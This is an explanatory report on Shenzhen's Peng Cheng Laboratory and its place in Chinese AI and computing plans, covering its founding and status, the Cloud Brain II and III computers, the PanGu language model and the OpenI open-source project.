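# Peng Cheng Laboratory in China's national AI and computing policy

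## What is Peng Cheng Laboratory, and which national plans concern it?

Peng Cheng Laboratory (鹏城实验室) is a state research laboratory in Shenzhen, a technology centre in southern China. It works on communications, computer networks and artificial intelligence. It also builds the Pengcheng Cloud Brain series of large AI computing systems, which it and its partners use to train models. The governments of Guangdong province and Shenzhen founded the laboratory in 2018, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)* by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China.

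China's leadership has set goals for AI and computing in a series of national plans since 2017. Several of them concern the laboratory's work, but a national plan usually passes through a ministry, a province and a city before anyone links it to a particular institution.

### Founding, leadership and size

Peng Cheng Laboratory probably began as part of a provincial scheme. In December 2017 Guangdong started its first four provincial laboratories, which the governor, Ma Xingrui, presented as a "reserve team" for national laboratories, China's top tier of state laboratory (Guangzhou Daily, 2017). One of the four was a laboratory for cyberspace science and technology in Shenzhen. Its main base was the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, and its partners included Peking University, Tsinghua University, Huawei, ZTE and Tencent. Guangzhou Daily did not use the name Peng Cheng, but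 this was very likely the same project, because the city and field match and Peng Cheng Laboratory started up three months later.

Peng Cheng Laboratory started in March 2018, according to China University Jobs' *Peng Cheng Laboratory*, an undated profile on a recruitment site that reads like the laboratory's own text. The profile is also the best available guide to the laboratory's size, though neither its figure nor MERICS's is a count of full-time researchers. It lists 31 academicians (members of China's national academies) and more than 1,800 people in all, including part-time staff and people who hold a second post elsewhere. MERICS gives a much smaller number, around 410 scientists, because it counts only those in fields designated as frontier or strategic.

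The laboratory's premises are large for an institution of its age. According to the recruitment profile, it has 144,000 square metres of offices in Shenzhen's Nanshan district and plans a campus of 2,039 mu (about 136 hectares), with 408,000 square metres of floor space in the first phase. The city has been directly involved in the building work. In November 2019, the Shenzhen Science, Technology and Innovation Commission published the international design tender, *国际招标公告* (2019).

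The director is Gao Wen, a computer scientist who works on multimedia and computer vision. Peking University's *GAO Wen* lists him as director of the laboratory and a chair professor at the university, with a doctorate from the University of Tokyo and membership of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He has been director for most of the laboratory's existence. MERICS lists him in that role in 2019. China Telecom Tianyi Cloud's *中国电信天翼云携手鹏城实验室成立算力网实验室助推科技强国建设* (2025), a company announcement of a joint laboratory on computing networks, reports that he attended a ceremony as director in April 2025.

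Peng Cheng Laboratory's own descriptions put networks first, although outsiders tend to know it for its AI computers. Its admissions notice for a joint doctoral programme, *2021年南方科技大学-鹏城实验室联合培养博士研究生专项计划招生简章* (2021), names its fields as communications, networks and intelligent information. A later notice from another partner, Sun Yat-sen University's *部分联合培养博士研究生专项计划简介* (2024), lists broadband communications, new kinds of network and "network intelligence". Of the 26 doctoral places in that programme for 2025, nine went to the university's school of computer science, five to electronics and communication engineering, and one to the school of artificial intelligence. This split is only a rough guide, because computer science departments also do plenty of AI. Some of the laboratory's research has little to do with AI models. Peking University (2026) announced that a doctoral student it trains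 jointly with the laboratory was co-first author of a *Nature* paper in February 2026 on joining optical fibre and wireless links in one system. Chinese plans for broadband and networks therefore concern the laboratory as much as plans for AI do.

The laboratory also works on cybersecurity and hosts what MERICS considers one of China's most sophisticated cyber ranges, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. MERICS reports that the Chinese military is believed to rehearse offensive operations there, but its evidence is circumstantial: the range's creator, Fang Binxing, who also designed China's internet censorship system, has called for using AI in cyberattacks.

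### What the legal form allows

MERICS and the recruitment profile both describe the laboratory as a new-type research and development institution (新型研发机构). The term, which is older than the laboratory, covers publicly backed research bodies with freer rules on hiring, pay and funding than traditional state institutes. Jia, Cheng and colleagues traced Chinese policies on such institutions from 1996 to 2022. They found that the policies began in 2006 and multiplied faster from 2014 and again from 2019, by which time the idea had spread widely among central departments and provinces.

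The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology issued the national rules, *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions*, in September 2019, a year and a half after the laboratory opened. The ministry tells these institutions to choose their own research topics and to set up and rearrange research units as the work requires. They recruit openly and pay market salaries that depend partly on performance. University staff may work for them part-time under contract, which helps to explain how a young laboratory could report 1,800 people.

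Such an institution may get its money from its founders, contracts, technology sales, government purchases of its services and research grants. It may also apply for the main national research programmes. Local governments may pay for its buildings, equipment, staff housing and running costs. When an invention reaches the market, the institution may reward researchers with shares, stock options or part of the project's income.

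Because two governments founded Peng Cheng Laboratory, its "new-type" status describes a looser way of running a state body. The 2019 rules let a new-type institution register as a private non-profit, a company or a "public institution", the usual legal form of Chinese universities and state institutes, although a preface to the English translation describes new-type institutions as "not state-run". The ministry also requires a Communist Party organisation inside each one and applies the principle that whoever sets up an institution can dissolve it. If an institution has diverse investors, a board should choose the director and review budgets and salaries. The 2019 document mostly lists permissions and encouragements, so it shows what the laboratory may do but not how far it uses each freedom.

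### How a plan gets from Beijing to Shenzhen

Chinese plans are made in stages, and the five-year plan is the clearest example. China has had five-year plans since 1953 (Harris, 2026, *Plenums and Plans in China*). The Communist Party's Central Committee first issues recommendations. The government then compiles an outline, the main planning document for the period, and the National People's Congress, China's legislature, votes on it. The Party issued its recommendations for the current plan in autumn 2025. The Congress voted on the outline on 12 March 2026 (China Daily, 2026). BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland, judged in *No major shifts in economic policy under China's newest five-year plan* (2026) that the plan conformed to the Party's recommendations and to priorities the leadership had already announced.

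Plans for a single field often start with the State Council, China's cabinet. It sent its 2017 AI plan, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, to every ministry and provincial-level government with a covering notice that reads "please carefully implement" in the English text.

Within months of the State Council's plan, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued an action plan that ran only to 2020 and included some measurable targets. *Translation* (2018), from DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy into English, describes the action plan as one of several documents that added detail to the State Council's plan.

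Provinces and cities then write their own versions. Shenzhen published its outline for the 14th five-year period in June 2021, three months after the national one. *从深圳“十四五”看大湾区如何打造科创产业高地*, a commentary on Shenzhen's outline, highlights its science facilities and research funding. Shenzhen also writes local versions of narrower central documents. In December 2018, the municipal government issued *关于加强基础科学研究实施办法*, a set of measures on basic research, expressly to carry out a State Council opinion from earlier that year. It added local targets: by 2022, research and development spending was to reach 4.28 per cent of the city's economic output, with 4.1 per cent of that spending going to basic research.

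In 2018 the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology opened a five-year programme on broadband communications and new networks, almost exactly the phrase that Sun Yat-sen University later used for the laboratory's fields. The first call, *“宽带通信和新型网络”重点专项2018年度项目申报指南*, set aside 820 million yuan for 24 research tasks. The ministry ran some of the projects jointly with Guangdong, and the institutions were named later. The province's science department put forward the applicants for joint projects that demonstrated applications. Joint projects on shared core technology had to give at least one part to an organisation in Guangdong.

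Central documents mostly set goals and describe types of institution, while particular projects and laboratories tend to be named in lower-level documents. If a State Council plan does not name a laboratory, that is only weak evidence that the plan does not concern it. A laboratory that works in a field covered by a plan has also not necessarily received a task under that plan.

### The plans

The New Generation AI Development Plan ("the 2017 AI plan" from here on) is the State Council's programme for Chinese AI up to 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) dates its completion to 8 July 2017 and its release to 20 July. China was to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, with a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan; achieve major breakthroughs in theory by 2025, with an industry worth 400 billion yuan; and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with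 an industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan is eight months older than Peng Cheng Laboratory and so could not have named it, but the State Council did provide for institutions of this kind, with the goal that China should have "a number of world-leading AI technology innovation and personnel training centers" by 2030.

The 14th Five-Year Plan covered 2021 to 2025, most of the laboratory's existence so far. The National People's Congress adopted the plan's outline in March 2021, based on recommendations the Party's Central Committee had issued the previous autumn.

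The push for "national strategic science and technology forces" runs through that plan and has no single founding document. The phrase is the official term for the institutions, headed by the national laboratories, that the state relies on for priority research. The Central Committee called for strengthening these forces in its 2020 recommendations, and the 14th outline devotes a chapter to them, but the idea was in circulation earlier: Ma Xingrui spoke of strengthening strategic scientific forces when he opened Guangdong's provincial laboratories in 2017. Peng Cheng Laboratory claims a place among them. In its 2021 admissions notice it calls itself a "base platform" for these forces in network information. A city list of organisations that host postdoctoral researchers, Shenzhen Municipal Government's *2026年深圳市博士后设站单位名单* (2026), now has it as "Pengcheng National Laboratory". (National laboratories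 are a small group, distinct from provincial laboratories and from the far more numerous "national key laboratories".)

The East Data West Computing programme concentrates China's data centres in eight hubs, which contain ten clusters, and sends suitable computing work from east to west. People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) explains that demand for computing is highest in eastern China, where data centres are expensive to run, while the west has plenty of resources and fewer customers. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main planning agency, launched the programme in full in February 2022 with three other central bodies.

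The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is now in effect. In its outline, the government assesses its own work and declares the main tasks of the 14th plan accomplished. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English version from a technical assistance project on Chinese law, has a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data.

### One goal on its way down

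The goal of more computing for AI appears at all of these levels. At the top, the 15th plan calls for further work on East Data West Computing and for a "national integrated computing power network". According to People's Daily, such a network sends data and computing tasks to wherever suitable machines are available. Remote surgery needs a fast route, while training a large AI model can be queued and run far away.

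At the ministerial level, the National Data Administration, the central agency for data policy, is largely responsible for this work. Its task is to speed up construction of a platform that monitors data centres across the country and matches computing tasks to machines.

Guangdong had taken up the technical side of the problem under the previous plan. The province's draft call for research projects, *2023年度广东省重点领域研发计划“通信与网络”重大专项申报指南*, cites its own 14th five-year plan for science and asks for a prototype network to connect large computing centres. A single centre on that network could be exaflop-scale, performing about a billion billion arithmetic operations a second. The province expected to fund one project for this, over two to three years.

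In Shenzhen, the same broad goal appears as industrial policy. Shenzhen Municipal Government's *2026年度深圳市重点产业研发计划*, the city's list of research priorities for industry, includes support for new AI chip designs, both for training models and for running them in robots, drones and phones. Across these documents, the goal changes from a national network to a research prototype to funding for chips. The documents come from two different planning periods, and nothing in them proves that one caused the next.

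A test version of the national monitoring and scheduling platform is already running, and People's Daily reports that it is at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen.

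## Which policy documents name the laboratory, and what do they ask of it?

The two governments that founded Peng Cheng Laboratory, Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen, both name it in their plans. They usually call for faster construction of the laboratory or its Pengcheng Cloud Brain. Shenzhen describes the third Cloud Brain in detail only in its newest plan. The city also uses the name "Pengcheng National Laboratory" there, which is strong evidence that the institution ranks as a national laboratory.

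These plans are largely instructions from a government to its own departments. When a province calls for faster construction of a laboratory, the order applies to the officials who provide land, money and permits at least as much as to the scientists. The two governments also often name the Cloud Brain without naming the institution that is to build it.

### The plans for 2021 to 2025

Guangdong's people's congress approved the province's outline in January 2021, and the government published it in April. 广东省人民政府's *广东省国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和2035年远景目标纲要* (2021) lists the laboratory in a box of key tasks for the Greater Bay Area, the group of cities around the Pearl River, including Hong Kong and Macao, that the province wants to become an international centre of innovation. The task is to "speed up the building of Peng Cheng Laboratory" ("加快建设鹏城实验室"). The same instruction covers Guangzhou Laboratory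 and provincial laboratories in eight fields, one of which is AI and the digital economy.

The box contains no research assignment for Peng Cheng. Elsewhere in the same section, the province lists its priority fields for basic research, with cyberspace science and technology first. That was also the field of Peng Cheng's likely predecessor, the provincial laboratory of 2017, but the government set it as a goal for the whole province rather than for any one institution.

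Shenzhen went further in its own outline, *深圳市国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和二〇三五年远景目标纲要* (2021). The city lists Peng Cheng among four "national and provincial laboratories" that it wants to build faster. It also wants to speed up "Pengcheng Cloud Brain phase III", one of ten large research facilities listed in the same box. In a chapter on the digital economy, the city again calls for faster work on the Cloud Brain, along with the local supercomputing centre, to make Shenzhen a leader in both AI computing and general supercomputing.

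Searching for "Pengcheng" alone would also return results unrelated to the laboratory, because the word (鹏城, roughly "city of the roc") is a nickname for Shenzhen and the city government uses it in other names. The same outline mentions a Pengcheng technical college and a "Pengcheng intelligent agent", a digital system for running the city.

Guangdong's science plan for the period, *广东省科技创新“十四五”规划*, also names the Cloud Brain. It calls for faster construction of the "Pengcheng Cloud Brain intelligent supercomputing platform", alongside a test facility for future networks in Shenzhen and an AI supercomputing platform in Zhuhai. It also calls for expanding the national supercomputing centres in Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

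### Shenzhen's plan for 2026 to 2030

Shenzhen's people's congress approved the city's current five-year plan outline on 11 February 2026, and the government released a public version in April. *深圳市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026) devotes one short clause to the laboratory itself, "高水平建设鹏城国家实验室" ("build Pengcheng National Laboratory to a high standard"). The clause opens a passage on strategic scientific forces, before the national key laboratories and those of the province and city.

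The Cloud Brain gets far more space. The city describes Cloud Brain III as a single, very large cluster that tightly couples high-performance AI chips and computing nodes. The project has to solve problems in connecting so many machines, in the software that runs on them and in dividing calculations efficiently among them. Researchers should be able to use the finished system to study the basic theory of very large neural networks, develop algorithms and run simulations. This is the most specific task that either government connects with the laboratory by name. Even so, the city does not say who will build the machine. It also sets no speed for Cloud Brain III, although it asks for at least 2 exaflops from the second phase of the supercomputing centre.

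In its chapter on AI, Shenzhen makes a firm commitment only to Cloud Brain III, which it will "complete and bring into use". It will "actively seek" (积极争取) an expansion of the "national training ground", apparently a site for training AI models. This wording suggests that the decision lies with the central government. The city will also "explore" (探索) a hybrid platform that adds quantum computing to supercomputing and AI. Cloud Brain III is late. The city reports that at least three facilities from its 2021 list, for synthetic biology, brain science and materials research, went into operation by 2025, while Cloud Brain III was still unfinished.

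Several of Shenzhen's other goals resemble the laboratory's work, although the city does not mention Peng Cheng in any of them. By 2030 Shenzhen wants more than 150 exaflops of computing available in real time, a target that covers the whole city. It also wants Chinese-made general AI models, better techniques for very large AI clusters and a test network for sixth-generation mobile communications. The city also plans a single network that joins supercomputers, AI computing centres and small data centres close to users.

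The city does sometimes assign work to a named institution, as in the same chapter, where it makes the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute (深圳河套学院), a new college, responsible for training AI specialists. But the April text is marked as a version for public release, so the city may have removed other assignments before publishing it. The missing names are therefore only weak evidence that Peng Cheng has no part in these goals.

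Guangdong's government also named the laboratory in its *Report on the Work of the Guangdong Government* (2026), delivered on 26 January. Governor Meng Fanli credited Peng Cheng with breakthroughs in advanced communications research in 2025, but did not say what they were. In the same review, he called the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute the "National AI Institute". At least in that speech, the provincial government treated Peng Cheng as a communications laboratory and gave the AI title to a neighbouring institute.

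The table sets out the five documents in order of date, with the science plan placed by the period it covers.

| Document | Issuer and date | Names the laboratory? | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong's 14th outline | Provincial government; approved January 2021, published April 2021 | Yes | Speed up building the laboratory (加快建设鹏城实验室) |
| Shenzhen's 14th outline | Municipal government; June 2021 | Yes; a separate passage on a national laboratory in the city gives no name | Speed up building the laboratory and Cloud Brain III |
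| Guangdong's science plan | Provincial government; for 2021–2025 | Names the Cloud Brain; its passages on national laboratories give no names | Speed up building the Cloud Brain platform |
| Guangdong's work report | Provincial government; January 2026 | Yes, in the review of 2025 | None in that passage, which reports breakthroughs in communications research |
| Shenzhen's 15th outline | Municipal government; approved February 2026, published April 2026 | Yes, as "Pengcheng National Laboratory" | Build the laboratory to a high standard; complete Cloud Brain III and bring it into use (建成投用) |

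### Is Peng Cheng formally a national laboratory?

In the national outline for the 14th five-year period, the central government called for a group of national laboratories in six fields: quantum information, photonics and microelectronics, network communications, artificial intelligence, biomedicine and modern energy systems. Peng Cheng's work would fit either network communications or artificial intelligence.

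Shenzhen's 14th outline lists the arrival of an unnamed national laboratory among the city's achievements of 2016 to 2020. In a later chapter, the city gives its national laboratory's field as "broadband communications and new networks" and wants it to become one of the world's top centres for research on network communications. This may be Peng Cheng, whose fields Sun Yat-sen University describes in nearly the same words. None of the other three laboratories in Shenzhen's list is a good match, since they work on biomedicine, on AI and the digital economy, and on agriculture. If it is Peng Cheng, becoming a top centre for network communications is the broadest research task that the city has set for it.

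Guangdong's documents support the same reading. Its science plan counts two national laboratories, the province's first, and ten provincial ones. Its outline names Peng Cheng and Guangzhou laboratories separately from the provincial group. That group doesn't include cyberspace science, the field of the 2017 laboratory, as one would expect if that laboratory had become a national one.

By 2026 the city was openly using the title in the 15th outline and in its list of organisations that host postdoctoral researchers. The municipal legislature reviewed and approved the outline, so the title is unlikely to be a mistake.

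Shenzhen's wording suggests that Peng Cheng is a national laboratory rather than a branch of one headquartered elsewhere. In 2021 the city used the word "bases" (基地) for national laboratory branches in quantum science and biomedicine, but described the communications laboratory as a national laboratory.

Peng Cheng is therefore almost certainly a national laboratory in the formal sense, and has probably been one since about 2020, but the record of its approval is missing. Guangdong refers to national laboratories that have "already won approval", but does not say there when they were approved or by whom.

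Official documents still differ on the laboratory's name. Meng's report uses "Peng Cheng Laboratory", at least in the English version, which the province provides for reference only. Shenzhen's legislature approved the longer name sixteen days later. The city had already listed a national laboratory among its achievements in 2021, so both names very probably refer to an institution of the same rank.

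This rank is compatible with the laboratory's status as a new-type research and development institution, though Shenzhen now treats laboratories and new-type institutions separately. In the 15th outline, it places Peng Cheng with the laboratories and gives a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute and a Tsinghua University institute, both in the city, as examples of new-type institutions.

### How much does "strategic force" mean?

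Government documents support Peng Cheng's claim to belong to the national strategic science and technology forces. In 2021 Shenzhen wrote of building strategic forces "with the national laboratory at their head", and in 2026 it listed Peng Cheng by name under the heading of strategic forces. Guangdong also discusses its laboratories in a section on strengthening strategic forces, with national laboratories as the core of the system and provincial ones as its backbone.

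But the label covers many institutions. Guangdong's science plan also applies it to national key laboratories, of which the province had 30 and wanted about 50 by 2025. The province tells its provincial laboratories to define their role as strategic forces more clearly. It also hopes that its laboratories as a whole, including some 450 provincial key laboratories, will become one of Guangdong's strategic forces. The label therefore sets Peng Cheng apart much less than the rank of national laboratory, which only two institutions in the province held when the government wrote the plan.

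Guangdong had reason to use the term generously, because a local government competing for central approval has an interest in presenting its institutions as strategic. In the same plan, the province lists a shortage of strategic forces and high-level research platforms among its weaknesses, and says it will try to attract more national laboratories or bases of them.

### What the rank brings

Guangdong's science plan promises more matching funds from the province and the cities for national laboratories that already have approval, though this passage gives no sums. The word "matching" (配套) implies that other money comes from elsewhere, presumably from the central government. The plan also offers help with buildings, recruitment, special policies and the trial use of research results.

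In return, the province expects the laboratories to focus on major national needs and to define their research directions and main tasks more clearly. It also wants them to solve important scientific problems and develop core technologies that are advanced, secure and under Chinese control. Guangdong links this work to what Chinese officials call the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), in which the state coordinates research institutes, universities and companies around a priority.

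These expectations limit a new-type institution's freedom to choose its own research topics. A national laboratory can still choose projects, but only within a field and a set of tasks that follow from national needs. How much freedom its researchers keep probably depends on the project. Shenzhen promises top scientists in general more control over staff, money, equipment and technical approach, but does not say whether work on national tasks is an exception.

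Less is public about oversight. Guangdong says it will follow the "requirements for building and running national laboratories", but it does not set them out in its section on laboratories. It gives more detail on the lower tiers, where it plans to evaluate each provincial laboratory by criteria suited to that laboratory, and to assess provincial key laboratories regularly and remove the weakest. Since the province refers to separate requirements for national laboratories, the main checks on Peng Cheng probably come from the central government.

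The Cloud Brain brings additional obligations because Guangdong and Shenzhen both class it as "major science and technology infrastructure" (重大科技基础设施), the official category for large research facilities such as particle accelerators and gene banks. Guangdong wants the owners of such facilities to open them to outside users on fair terms and to share public data wherever they should. Shenzhen also wants large facilities to "lay eggs along the way" (沿途下蛋), meaning to produce useful results during construction, and wants local companies to turn those results into products.

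## What has the laboratory done towards the goals of the 2017 AI plan?

Peng Cheng Laboratory's main contribution to the goals of the 2017 AI plan has been in computing. With Huawei, it built a large computer from Chinese AI chips in 2020, and it is now building a much bigger one. It also helped train some of the first very large Chinese language models and supports an open-source community, although companies now make China's leading models. It has contributed much less to basic AI theory.

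In the 2017 plan, the State Council described the relevant goals as kinds of facility and research, and set no target for computing capacity. In DigiChina's translation, the plan calls for China to "establish AI supercomputing centers" and to build "AI open-source software platforms". The State Council listed chips for neural networks and AI operating systems among the key technologies, and expected "major breakthroughs in basic theories for AI" by 2025. Supercomputing centres are a small item in the plan, listed in the same entry as online education and safety systems for nuclear power.

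### Cloud Brain I and II

The laboratory's first Cloud Brain, which dates from 2019, ran on processors from the American company Nvidia, according to *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*, China Economic Review's summary of a report by the Chinese news outlet Caixin.

The laboratory switched to Huawei for Cloud Brain II, which is based on Huawei's Atlas 900 cluster. The Atlas 900 combines Kunpeng processors for general computing with Ascend processors for the repetitive arithmetic of AI. SHINE's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI* puts the first phase's capacity at 100 PFLOPS. This announcement reads like Huawei's own text and is undated, but it is probably from late 2019, when Huawei had just launched the Atlas 900.

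The full Pengcheng Cloud Brain II machine began trial operation in October 2020 with 1,000 PFLOPS, as Shenzhen Daily's *Pengcheng Cloud Brain II tops rankings* (2020) reported. It takes up about 3,000 square metres of an industrial park in Nanshan district, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020).

The 1,000 PFLOPS figure is a theoretical maximum for 16-bit arithmetic, a low precision that suits AI. *Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System of the Peng Cheng Cloud Brain*, slides by the laboratory's director, Gao, for the United Nations' AI for Good programme, lists the speed of each Ascend 910 chip as 256 trillion operations a second. The machine has 4,096 of these chips, which makes about 1,050 PFLOPS. Its 2,048 general-purpose processors add only about 1 PFLOPS, by Shenzhen Daily's figures. Cloud Brain II is therefore a specialised machine,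 and its headline figure is not comparable with those of supercomputers for weather or physics.

The builders also changed the standard design. According to Gao, the nodes have four Kunpeng processors instead of two common x86 processors, and the data links are four times as fast. The builders doubled the relative capacity of the network between groups of machines. Processors constantly exchange results during a large training run, so slow links leave them idle. Gao does not say which changes came from the laboratory and which from Huawei.

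Cloud Brain II did well in international tests, and its best-known result was for data storage rather than calculation. In November 2020 it came first in the IO500, a ranking of how fast large computers store and retrieve data. Its score of 7,043.99 was four times that of the previous year's winner, and it was the first Chinese system to top the ranking. The laboratory ran the test with Huawei and Tsinghua University.

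A better measure for AI is MLPerf, which times how long a system takes to train a standard model. Gao reports results from June 2021 for systems with equal numbers of chips. With 1,024 chips, Cloud Brain II trained an image classifier in 0.65 minutes, slower than Nvidia's A100 at 0.58. With 256 chips, it came first in training a language model, taking 2.69 minutes compared with 3.36 for the A100. The Nvidia time in the language test came from an earlier round of MLPerf, so the comparison favors the newer Chinese result. The results still show that a cluster of Huawei chips could train standard models at about the speed of Nvidia's best chips of the time.

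In July 2026 the project won a first prize in China's National Science and Technology Progress Award. The laboratory led the project, and its partners included Huawei, Peking University and Tsinghua University. Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (2026) credits the project with leading the construction of 25 AI computing centres and helping Huawei sell Ascend chips on a large scale. It reports total shipments of more than a million of the chips concerned.

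The prize is good evidence that the central government considers Cloud Brain II a success. The sales are weaker evidence of the laboratory's influence, because Huawei had strong reasons to sell its chips anyway and American export controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to want them. The laboratory's contribution was probably to show other buyers, early on, that thousands of Ascend chips could work together.

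### Cloud Brain III

Official documents confirm the Cloud Brain III project and its location, but not its planned size. The Shenzhen Municipal Government's list of major projects for 2026 includes a "Pengcheng Cloud Brain" major science facility under Pengcheng National Laboratory. A separate entry covers the building work, which the laboratory shares with the company developing Guangming Science City, a research district in northern Shenzhen. The government's 2025 list, *深圳市2025年重大项目清单*, also includes the facility. Neither list uses the number III, but *Guangming Science City* (2024), from the Commerce Bureau of Shenzhen Municipality, places Cloud Brain III in the same district.

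The project also appears to have central approval. *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press, describes it as the only facility in Shenzhen on the national list of major science facilities for the 14th five-year period. In his slides, Gao also links the Cloud Brain to the National Development and Reform Commission's facilities for that period.

China Economic Review reports that Gao gave the planned capacity of 16,000 PFLOPS as an upper limit at a forum at Peking University, where he also said that the machine would use Huawei's Ascend 910C chip. Cailian Press repeated the figure in June 2026 as the capacity of the finished machine. The figure is therefore a credible statement of the laboratory's intentions, though the city's project lists and five-year outline do not confirm it. None of these reports gives the numerical precision. If the precision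 is the same as for Cloud Brain II, the new machine will be 16 times as fast.

Cloud Brain III is at least a year and a half late. Caixin had expected it between late 2024 and early 2025. In October 2026, 10,000 PFLOPS, just under two-thirds of the planned capacity, went into trial operation while building continued, according to *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026), a short item on the Chinese infrastructure news site 睿思网.

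| Stage | Date | AI computing (PFLOPS) | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II, first phase | Late 2019 | 100 | Huawei Ascend 910 |
| Cloud Brain II, complete | October 2020 | 1,000 | Huawei Ascend 910 |
| Cloud Brain III, trial operation | October 2026 | 10,000 | Chinese; Ascend 910C planned |
| Cloud Brain III, complete | Not yet finished | 16,000 planned | Ascend 910C planned |

In June 2026 the new machine repeated its predecessor's win in the IO500, a storage benchmark, scoring 603,334, about 86 times Cloud Brain II's winning score of 2020. According to *603334分，斩获双料第一* (2026), a report in China's official science newspaper, 科技日报, the design lets data pass directly between the network and the storage drives, which reduces losses on the way. The system can move more than 100 terabytes a second. Fast storage helps AI training because a large cluster has to read huge data sets and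 regularly save copies of the model.

Cailian Press also reports that the finished machine will be China's largest single science facility for research on neural networks with a trillion parameters. This compares it only with other large research facilities, and companies may have clusters of similar size or larger. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Sugon exhibited a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI processors in July 2026. Such a cluster would reach 16,000 PFLOPS if each processor performed 160 trillion operations a second, which is well below the speed of each Ascend 910 chip in Cloud Brain II.

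The Cloud Brain series has met the plan's call for AI supercomputing centres, but most of China's AI computing capacity is elsewhere. The country had 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), which cites the National Data Administration. The 10,000 PFLOPS of Cloud Brain III now on trial equal about 0.6 per cent of that, and the finished machine would equal about 1 per cent.

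### Language models

The laboratory's best-known model is PanGu-α, a Chinese language model that it trained with Huawei in 2021. The largest version has 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns from data. Gao calls it the first Chinese language model of that size. The team filtered 80 terabytes of text down to about 1.1 terabytes for training.

A model of this size needs about 400 gigabytes for its parameters alone, at two bytes each, which is far more than one processor can hold. The team therefore placed different layers of the model on different groups of processors, split some calculations within a layer across several processors, and ran copies of the model on different batches of text. This required a cluster with fast links between its machines, such as Cloud Brain II.

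Huawei supplied the chips and the laboratory supplied the machine, but it is less clear how they divided the work on the PanGu model. Gao presents PanGu as one of the laboratory's own models, while MERICS says the Cloud Brain helped Huawei train language models.

The evidence for PanGu's quality comes from a much smaller version. Gao compares a 2.6-billion-parameter PanGu model with CPM, another Chinese model of the same size, on 16 language tasks. PanGu did better on 11 tasks without any worked examples, on 12 with one example and on 13 with a few. This suggests that the data and training method were sound, but it does not test the 200-billion-parameter model.

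The laboratory also worked with Baidu, the search company, on ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a language model with 260 billion parameters that appeared in December 2021. They trained it on Nvidia chips at Baidu and Ascend chips at the laboratory. Baidu led the work and used its own software framework, PaddlePaddle, so the laboratory mainly contributed computing power.

By 2021 Gao was listing the laboratory's other models, which covered images, several kinds of media at once, translation and data structured as networks. In a translation test, a system based on PanGu scored 20.4 from Chinese into Arabic and 43.7 from Arabic into Chinese, while Baidu's translator scored 14.6 and 34.3. GDToday's *Peng Cheng Laboratory unveiled Peng Cheng · Nebula System* reported that in 2023 the laboratory released a research platform for astronomy and satellite images that runs on Cloud Brain II.

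More recently, MERICS reports, the laboratory's Cloud Brain has helped to deploy Chinese models developed elsewhere, such as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, on Chinese chips. This is useful because software written for Nvidia chips needs adapting before it runs well on Ascend. But running a finished model is much easier than training one, so this is not evidence that the laboratory could have made R1.

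In 2026 the laboratory seems to contribute to China's leading models mainly by supplying computing technology. When Shenzhen Special Zone Daily listed the achievements of the Cloud Brain II project in July, it named models by the speech technology company iFlytek and by China Mobile, but none by the laboratory. According to the newspaper, the project supports the training and use of more than half of China's home-grown large models. "Support" could mean anything from training on the laboratory's machine to using software it helped write, so the figure doesn't measure how many models the laboratory trained.

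### Open source and basic research

OpenI (启智), the laboratory's main open-source project, is a community for sharing AI software, data and models. Gao describes it as the work of AITISA, an industry alliance of companies, universities and research institutes. OpenI was active by early 2019 and has its own software licence, council and technical committee. Gao has promoted it internationally as one of three things the laboratory offers AI researchers, along with computing power and secure data. He also announced a fund of at least 10 million yuan over three years from 2020 to reward developers.

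A companion site, iHub, hosts more than 26,000 projects by Gao's count. He describes about 20,000 of its AI algorithms as mirrors, or copies of code published elsewhere. Local copies are useful if Chinese developers lose access to a foreign site, but they are not evidence that the community writes much software of its own. The number of contributors, about 1,500, is a better measure of the community's size.

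OpenI has done more for Chinese software frameworks, the tools developers use to build and train models. In three rounds of work in 2021, its members converted more than 70 models to run on MindSpore, Huawei's framework. Gao says these made up over 60 per cent of the converted models in MindSpore's public collection. Huawei gained directly from this work, because researchers have little use for a chip that does not run their usual models.

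The 2017 plan made the Ministry of Science and Technology responsible for major AI projects and for an office to carry out the plan. OpenI is only loosely linked to that work. Gao writes that AITISA set up OpenI against the background of the national AI strategy, and he lists a "new generation AI open innovation platform" among the national purposes of Cloud Brain II. The ministry uses the same phrase for AI platforms it officially designates. Gao does not say that the ministry chose or paid for either project, so his slides are evidence that the laboratory wanted its work to fit the plan, but not that it had a task under it.

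The laboratory has also worked on the plan's goal of shared public data for AI. Under Gao's scheme, a hospital or city office keeps its data on a secure platform. An outside developer tests a program on sample data, then sends it to the platform, which runs it on the real data and releases only results such as a model's parameters. The main risk is that someone hides private data in those results, so the platform checks them before release. Gao gives no figures for how many institutions use the scheme.

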